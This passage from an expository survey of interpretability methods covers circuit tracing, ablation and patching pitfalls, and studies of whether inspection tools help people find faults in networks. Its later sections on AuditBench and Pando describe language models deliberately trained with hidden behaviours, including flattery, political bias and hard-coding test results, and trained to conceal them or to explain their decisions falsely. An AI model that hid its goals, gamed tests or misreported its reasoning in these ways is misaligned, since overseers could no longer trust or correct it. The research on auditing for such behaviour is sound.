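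A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, since nothing outside it should be able to do the task. Suppose the full model scores 5 and the model with every neuron set to its average value scores 1. If the circuit alone scores 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If the remaining neurons alone score 1.2, its completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect values on both measures, averaged over four kinds of sentence. Arora and colleagues credit this to two changes. They used the activations inside the MLP instead of its output vector, which made circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced the usual attribution method, which averages gradients over several steps, with one called RelP. RelP treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by the factor it applied on that input, then computes an ordinary gradient in one backward pass.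 Where the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, RelP halves the gradient to avoid counting the product twice. For example, if *z* = *x* × *x*, then *x* times the gradient is 2*x*², which is double *z*.

A small set of neurons can still have a complicated structure. When the researchers removed connections instead of neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. The sentences also follow a few fixed patterns, so we can't infer that 200 neurons would suffice for a more varied task.

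For the question about Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Arora and colleagues picked 23 that had clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. They chose the steering strength separately for each group, from −4 to 4, so there were several chances to find a strength that changed the answer.

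### Describing circuits automatically

Sorting 257 neurons by hand is slow, and the later pipeline, ADAG, automates it. For every neuron in a circuit, ADAG lists how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next word. It groups neurons that are similar on both lists. Language models then describe each group and score the descriptions by how well they predict the lists. On eight groups that people had put together for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored about the same as an expert's (0.77 against 0.78). The automatic descriptions of outputs scored higher than the expert's (0.81 against 0.65), though the program could choose the best of 20 attempts.

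Arora and colleagues ablated the groups ADAG had found for this question. Most had little effect on the answer by themselves, but ablating the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%.

They then applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes leads the Llama model to give dangerous medical advice. In the prompt, a user in a hurry has lost track of some pills and calls the model's earlier advice ridiculous. The model gave a harmful answer in 28% of 50 attempts. They also had about 150 variants of the prompt that produced harmful answers at different rates. For each group of neurons, they could therefore compare how its attribution correlated with harmful answers across the variants with what happened when they changed its activations.

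| Label of the group | Correlation with harmful answers | Harmful answers with the group at zero | Harmful answers with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The "pills safety redirect" and "ridiculous-to-introductory" groups behaved as their correlations predict, but the other two did not. Removing the "medication safety deflection" group eliminated harmful answers, although its label and negative correlation suggest that they would become more common. Removing and doubling the "unsafe pill advice framing" group both made harmful answers more common. Removing the "pills safety redirect" group had a strong effect, but it also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%.

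Automatic labels can also suggest experiments. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a simpler pipeline, which groups features without considering their layer, their position in the prompt or the connections between them. In one graph, it found groups related to rivers although the prompt did not mention water. Gemma-2-2B continued the text with "Fork of the Flathead River", so the groups may reflect planning. Ablating them and checking whether the model still mentions the river would test this.

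### When removing a unit changes nothing

Ablation can miss a unit that matters. Suppose two units, *A* and *B*, both signal "Texas", and either is enough for the model to answer "Austin". With activations of 0 or 1, the score for "Austin" is

*y* = *A* + *B* − *AB*.

| Situation | *A* | *B* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *A* removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *B* removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
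| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who ablates one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Attribution leads to the same mistake, because the gradient of *y* with respect to *A* is 1 − *B*, which is zero on this prompt. Removing both units reveals their role, but Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, too many to test them all. Patching can show that *A* is sufficient. If both units are inactive on another prompt, inserting the value of *A* from the Dallas prompt raises *y* from 0 to 1.

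The example also shows why researchers need a second measure besides faithfulness. A circuit containing only *A* has a perfect faithfulness of 1, because it produces the full score alone. But its completeness is also 1, instead of the ideal 0, because *B* can produce the full score too. A researcher can tell from this that the circuit leaves something out.

In a language model, the backup may not be active until something fails. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the most likely next word, with all other layers held fixed.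 The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though losing a layer should also disturb the layers that depend on it. In the researchers' examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation than before, which they called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Some late MLPs also normally lower the logit of the most likely word, and they lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that had contributed 2 to the logit would lower the logit by only 0.6, and a researcher relying on ablation would underestimate the layer's contribution by a factor of more than three.

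Earlier researchers had suspected that the effect came from dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random and so encourages the network to develop backups. McGrath and colleagues ruled that out for this model, which was trained without dropout, but they could not identify the cause.

Layers also counteract one another when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's vector tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Unrelated vectors with this many dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. They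 suggest that this helps explain why steering often needs extreme strengths, because the next layer may remove part of what the researcher adds.

### When a patch opens a new route

Redundancy hides units that matter, while patching can make a direction look important when the model does not use it. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units have the activations

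*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*),

and the output is *y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which always equals *x*. The third unit does all the work. The first copies the input but has no connection to the output, like unit *A* in the snow network. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

Now suppose a researcher patches only the direction that combines the first two units equally, (1, 1, 0). The current input is 1, so *h* is (1, 0, 1), and the patch comes from an input of 5, where *h* is (5, 0, 5). Matching the two along this direction adds (2, 2, 0) to the current *h*, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, so the direction passes the test perfectly even though the signal normally travels through the third unit. The patch uses the difference in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second unit, which does affect the output but is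 normally silent.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real model, GPT-2 Small. They gave it unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to somebody, so the missing last word should be "Mary". They used optimisation to search one MLP layer for the direction that, when patched, most increased the model's preference for "John". Earlier work had found that this layer contributed little to the task.

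| What the researchers patched | Reduction in the preference for the correct name |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| The direction found by optimisation | 46.7% |
| That direction without the part that cannot reach the output | 13.5% |
| Only the part that cannot reach the output | 0% |

Patching one direction had a large effect, yet patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, slightly helped the model. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared after the researchers removed a component that cannot influence anything by itself. Both results fit the pattern in the three-unit network. The effect of a direction in the residual stream, found with the same program, fell only from 140.7% to 127.5% after a similar removal. Values above 100% usually mean that the model came to prefer the wrong name.

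Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They credit the work with advancing the field but attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The three-unit network lends some support to the first objection. Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that one can rotate the axes describing its hidden layer so that the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries the signal, but they argued that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different parts of the model. Whichever side is right about the word "illusion", comparing a direction with the whole layer takes little compute and would have given reason for doubt here.

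### Zero, average or a value from another prompt

The measured effect of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Suppose a neuron's activation is usually close to 10, is 12 on the Dallas prompt, and raises the logit for "Austin" by 0.5 for each unit of activation. Setting the activation to zero lowers the logit by 6, while setting it to its average of 10 lowers the logit by 1. The drop of 6 is the neuron's whole contribution, including the roughly constant 5 that it adds on every prompt, and the drop of 1 is the part specific to this prompt.

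If the neuron's activation is never near zero, setting it to zero may also make later layers behave in ways they never do on real text. An average can be just as unusual. A neuron whose activation is always either 0 or 6 might have an average of 4. McGrath and colleagues instead used real activations from 15 other prompts, but the effects varied so much between prompts that they had to average the effects. It is safest to try more than one replacement. Arora and colleagues used averages for their main results on verbs and repeated some of the tests with zeros. MLP neurons still gave the smallest circuits, so that conclusion does not depend on which replacement they used.

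### Supporting a limited causal claim

Even a modest claim, such as that neuron 8079 helps Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct name a state's capital in questions like the one about Dallas, needs to be tested against a rival explanation. The neuron might instead make the model more confident in whatever answer it already favours. If so, steering it should also disrupt answers to "Which state contains Dallas?", but if the neuron only promotes capitals, those answers should not change.

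The claim should also predict something about inputs that weren't used to choose the neuron. Arora and colleagues examined the neuron because of its high attribution on the Dallas question, then steered it on the other questions in their set. This is a reasonable start, but all 50 questions have the same style. A harder test would fix the replacement value in advance and use new wordings, or countries instead of states.

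A control shows how much of the effect any similar intervention would produce. The researchers could ablate other neurons in layer 23 that are about as active on the same questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly uses random networks as a baseline for probes. For a direction found by optimisation, the control should include patching the whole layer.

Finally, the claim needs a number and an estimate of its uncertainty. If ablating the neuron changed the top answer on 30 of 50 new questions, the rate would be 60%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If ablating comparable neurons changed the top answer on 2 of the 50, a researcher could write that replacing neuron 8079 with its average changes the top answer on about 60% of such questions, compared with 4% for similar neurons.

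## Whether inspection tools help people find and fix faults

A developer with a faulty network wants to know whether an inspection tool will help find the cause faster than reading the code, trying other inputs or searching the training data. Toolmakers mostly demonstrate their tools on examples they picked themselves, which doesn't answer that question. A test would need to give people a faulty network without telling them the cause, and compare debugging with and without the tool. Schoop's trial of Umlaut did this, but Umlaut doesn't examine the activations of inner layers.

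### From a family of models down to one neuron

*iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) presents a system that does show those activations, for developers who train their own networks. The developer adds some logging code to a Keras program. At each checkpoint during training, the system saves the weights, a sample of test images and every layer's activations for those images. For 18 small models trained on handwritten digits, with eleven checkpoints each, the saved data took up about 70 gigabytes.

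The top level of the display shows all the models in an experiment as a tree, with lines linking each model to the versions derived from it. Double-clicking a model opens its layers and their operations. Double-clicking a layer shows its neurons and those of the layer before, joined by the largest weights. Each neuron is coloured by its average activation for the classes the user selects. Because a layer can have thousands of neurons, the program draws only those with one of the largest weights or one of the ten highest or lowest averages. At every level, users can apply tools such as histograms, or colour the parts by statistics such as variance and skew to see where something unusual might be.

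Spinner and colleagues took three use cases from interviews with developers. In the first, a developer compares the accuracy, size and speed of several versions of an image classifier to choose one for a device with little memory. Many weights in one layer stay close to zero, which suggests that the layer before it lets too little information through, so the developer rebalances the two layers.

The other cases concern a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short random vector and rebuilds the image from it. Training has to balance the quality of the rebuilt image against how closely the vectors follow a normal distribution. In the second case, the developer compares versions with different balances. The variance of the activations is 2.02 in a version that favours the normal distribution and 12.38 in one that favours image quality.

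In the third case, no balance works. The system marks two layers as strongly skewed, and a histogram shows that their activations are never negative. These layers are supposed to output the mean and the logarithm of the variance of a normal distribution, both of which must be able to fall below zero. The layers' graph shows the mistake, a ReLU function that turns negative values into zero. This resembles ordinary debugging with a breakpoint. It works because the programmer gave these layers a specific role, unlike most hidden units, and so knows what values they should be able to take.

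Four people with master's-level training tried the system in two-hour sessions, with a researcher there to help. All four reached the goals of the first two cases, in 22 to 40 minutes. In the optional third case, they received both the faulty and repaired versions and had to work out what had changed. They found the difference but didn't see a major improvement, perhaps because both versions produced blurry images. The researchers knew every fault beforehand, and nobody had to find an unknown one without guidance.

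The participants said that the system saved time and effort compared with their usual workflow, but none of them did the tasks that way for comparison. The study therefore can't show that they would have needed longer with a notebook and a few plots, and Spinner and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the evaluation as proof of effectiveness. A study like this can show that people are able to use a tool and what they find missing from it. Three of the four participants asked for a confusion matrix, a table of how often a model mistakes each class for each other class, which can be made without inspecting any activations.

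### Planted triggers in an image classifier

Experimenters can measure success more strictly if they plant the fault themselves and ask other people to identify it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with 12 trojans, which are planted associations between a trigger in the image and a wrong label. They altered or relabelled a small share of the ImageNet training images, then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the resulting dataset. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

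Four trojans are triggered by a pasted patch. A smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph, for example, produces the label "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Four are triggered by a style, such as the texture of elephant skin, which always produces "ice cream". The last four are triggered by an object that is naturally in the scene, such as a fork, which produces "cicada" 30.8% of the time. Some of the patches and styles work on only one class of image. A green star, for instance, produces "orangutan" only on photographs of wallets.

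Casper and colleagues tested nine tools that synthesise or search for images likely to produce the wrong label. For each trojan, people saw ten images from one tool and chose the trigger from eight options. Each tool had its own group of 100 people, and another 100 saw the images from all nine.

With the best single tool, people were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, the share *s* who did recognise it satisfies

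*s* + (1 − *s*)/8 = 0.49,

which gives *s* ≈ 0.42. Showing the images from all the tools together did best overall, but the advantage wasn't statistically significant. No tool was successful with the style trojans.

The most successful tools were based on attacks on classifiers. They use an image generator to make patches that push a photograph towards the wrong label, or search for real pictures with the same effect. Feature visualizations built from waves, as in the 2017 article, were among the least successful. So were pictures of inner neurons, even though Casper and colleagues had chosen neurons for their effect on the wrong label. They doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer and kept the ten that raised that label's score most. Pictures of the output unit were more useful. Casper and colleagues suggest that several neurons together usually recognise a trigger,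 and that pictures of single neurons add distracting details unrelated to it.

They also tried 16 attribution methods, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a label. This was an easier test, because the images already contained the trigger and the methods only had to highlight it. Most did little or no better than an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no information about the network. In the 2024 thesis *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper concludes that such methods can reveal a fault only if the developer already has images that trigger it.

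The 49% probably overstates how well the nine tools would do in practice. Each tool was given the wrong label and used to search for its causes, whereas a developer with no reason to suspect "bullfrog" would have to examine all 1,000 classes. The test also listed the correct answer among its eight options. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that real faults may be harder to find than trojans, which tend to be strong associations.

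A later contest asked entrants to identify trojans without a list of options. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same network had four further trojans, whose triggers the organisers kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four. One of those two entries also set a new record on the original multiple-choice test, although it still failed on the style trojans.

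Both of these entries compared the faulty network with a clean one. TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson, turns the name of a concept into a direction *v* in the network's activations and computes

sensitivity = *v* · ∇ₕ logit_c,

which estimates how much the score for class *c* rises when the activations *h* move towards that concept. It then lists the concepts to which the faulty network is much more sensitive than a clean classifier. If "carrot" raises the score for "drum" only in the faulty network, it is probably the trigger. Like the comparison of activation logs that exposed the bug in the compressed MobileNet, the approach works only for a developer who has a clean copy.

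### Hidden behaviours in language models

Similar contests with language models measure how much access to a model's activations helps beyond ordinary conversation with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier audit by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. The team that failed could only chat with the model, while the other three had both its weights and its training data. The audit therefore can't show how much of the three teams' success came from looking inside the model.

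AuditBench tests inspection tools separately on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. All received further training not to admit it, by a weaker or a stronger method. The investigators were AI agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and didn't know the planted behaviour. Each agent could chat with the model and, except in the baseline condition, use one additional tool. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for every combination of model and tool.

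Agents that could only chat with the target succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tools didn't use activations. One had a second language model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format, which raised success to 58.0%. Success reached 53.2% with a similar tool that made the target write the user's next message, and 51.6% with one that made it continue an answer somebody else had begun.

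Whether tools that read or changed activations helped the agents depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On models trained on documents with the weaker method of concealment, these tools raised the agents' success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger method, they lowered it by three to four points. Steering the target towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3% overall, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agents followed these false leads.

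A sparse autoencoder helped agents investigate one of the models that express scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turns to specific laws. Agents with chat alone found this behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations, and agents with the autoencoder found it in 8. The autoencoder's features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agents knew what to ask about. But agents using either of two tools that don't rely on activations found it in 15 of 16.

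In other cases, the agents didn't use the evidence they had. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. For this model, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think verifying a hypothesis is much easier than coming up with the right one. More capable agents might make better use of the same features.

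The comparison may also have put the activation readers at a disadvantage. They analysed the target's activations on 50 general questions about itself, whereas agents could give the prompt-writing tools a hint about what to look for. A model that changes its behaviour only for Anthropic researchers may show little sign of this when answering general questions, and none of the activation tools helped agents find that behaviour.

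### Predicting decisions from ten examples

An investigator can also learn a lot by asking the model to explain itself, so the benefit of an inspection tool may disappear once the comparison group can ask too. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando* by training 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. One model, for example, is given ten fields about a car, such as its colour and horsepower, and decides whether to buy it by a rule that depends on only one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned to give a false explanation, and a third were not trained to explain it.

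For each model, GPT-5.1 worked out a rule from ten decisions and, in most conditions, one other source of information. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 new cases. Each percentage is the share of those cases that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
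| Attribution by RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Attribution by ordinary gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking a model to explain itself works best when its explanation is truthful. Otherwise, attribution has a modest advantage, especially with RelP, which Arora and colleagues used to trace circuits. RelP's lead over no further information grew to about ten points when there were only three decisions to learn from. Features and circuit graphs made no reliable difference.

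To find the reason, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that each method gave to the fields. After accounting for a field's name and value, whether the field was part of the rule explained a further 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but at most about 2% for the methods based on features or on reading out words. Scores from these methods mostly reflected which field was being scored. A feature for horsepower is active when the text mentions horsepower, whether or not the model uses horsepower for the decision. The two snow units posed the same problem, and gradients could also tell them apart.

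The gains look smaller beside another simple method. A program that never looked inside the model assumed that the rule was a decision tree, sampled many trees, and took a vote among those that fitted the ten decisions. It scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones. Its assumption was correct, but an auditor of a real model wouldn't know what form the rule took. All these models are also small, with rules planted by narrow training, so the results are little evidence of how attribution would perform on a behaviour that a large model picked up by itself.

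### Faults that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs a language model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. Another model picks out surprising answers. An agent then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the surprising behaviour still occurs.

In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. It said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this error in 26 of 30 answers, and in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`. It had evidently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic. An investigation like this costs one or two dollars and doesn't require access to activations.

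The researchers used the results to test three tools that read activations: sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Several members of the team had helped to develop the last two. Claude Opus 4.8 saw a conversation and a proposed edit and estimated, with and without the tools, the probability that the edit would change the behaviour substantially. Its score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings, and no difference was distinguishable from zero. The results were similar with two other predictor models, and overnight automatic tuning by Claude Fable 5 didn't help.

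The tools did influence individual predictions, improving some and worsening others. Their outputs usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but not how the two were related. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's texts stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

This seems to conflict with AuditBench, where the same kinds of tool sometimes helped. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to how the faults arose. Narrow training leaves concepts in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. Ordinary mistakes usually come from something in the prompt, such as the name `max`, which anyone can read without a tool.

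One reply is that inspection tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues also examined this use, taking four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. For every combination of model and case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because somebody had translated the prompts in its training data but not the answers. Somebody with access to the training data could check a guess like that by searching for prompts and answers in different languages. An inspection tool saves little work if it suggests what a language model would have guessed without it. The evidence is limited, however,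 because there were only four cases and the researchers wrote the descriptions knowing the answers, which may have made the guesses a little easier.

The activation atlas is a partial counterexample, because nobody had planted the weaknesses that its noodle and baseball patches exploited. But the experimenters didn't check whether people could have thought of equally effective patches by looking at training photographs.

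The test by Karvonen and colleagues also favours the simple method by design. It includes only behaviours that an edit to the prompt can explain, and it excludes steering and patching because changing the model's activations would come close to running the experiment itself. Inspection may be more useful for questions that editing the prompt can't answer, such as whether a model internally represented its situation as a possible test when its output didn't mention one, but those questions also have no known answer to check the tool against.

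### From diagnosis to repair

Most of these studies stop once somebody has identified the fault. Transluce also tried to correct one, using Monitor, a 2024 interface that draws on the laboratory's neuron descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tends to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8, a mistake that was already well known. Monitor grouped the active neurons by their descriptions, and the groups included neurons for the September 11 attacks and for Bible verses. Both suggest a reading in which 9.11 does come after 9.8, as a date or as chapter and verse. When Transluce suppressed those neurons, the model gave the right answer.

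The diagnosis is plausible, but the question has only two possible answers, so any intervention that disturbs the model could also produce the right one. Suppressing other, equally active neurons as a control would show how often that happens. The repair might also have made the model favour the number with fewer digits. It would then get other pairs wrong, such as 9.5 and 9.61, where the longer number is bigger both as a decimal and as a verse. And if the diagnosis is right, the same suppression should make the model worse at saying which of two verses comes later, which a developer would want to know before shipping the repair.

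Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises Silico, a commercial platform from 2026 with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. According to the company, Silico can show whether predictions rest on real understanding or on accidents of the dataset, detect problems such as undertraining, and "diagnose failures before they occur in production". The page gives no success rates, no comparison with other methods and no example of a fault that a customer found and repaired. The practitioners whom Zohra and Johnson interviewed were wary of tools that promise to do everything, and Goodfire promises that Silico works on all types of AI model. Goodfire could test some of its claims on the public AuditBench models by counting how many of the 14 behaviours an agent finds with Silico and without it.
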